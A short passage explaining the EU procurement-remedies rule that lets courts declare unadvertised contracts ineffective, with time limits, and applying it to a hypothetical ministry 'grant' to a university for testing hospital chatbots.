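National authorities face a stronger remedy. Under the EU's directive on procurement remedies, a national court can declare a contract ineffective if the authority should have advertised it and did not. A competitor may have up to six months after signing to ask for this. The authority can cut that to 30 days by publishing an award notice that justifies the lack of competition, but an authority that believes it has made a grant is unlikely to publish one.

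In the chatbot example, a commercial evaluator could therefore sue five months after the ministry signed its "grant" agreement with the university. If the court found that the ministry was really buying reports for the hospitals, the university could lose the rest of its €600,000 with half the chatbots still untested.
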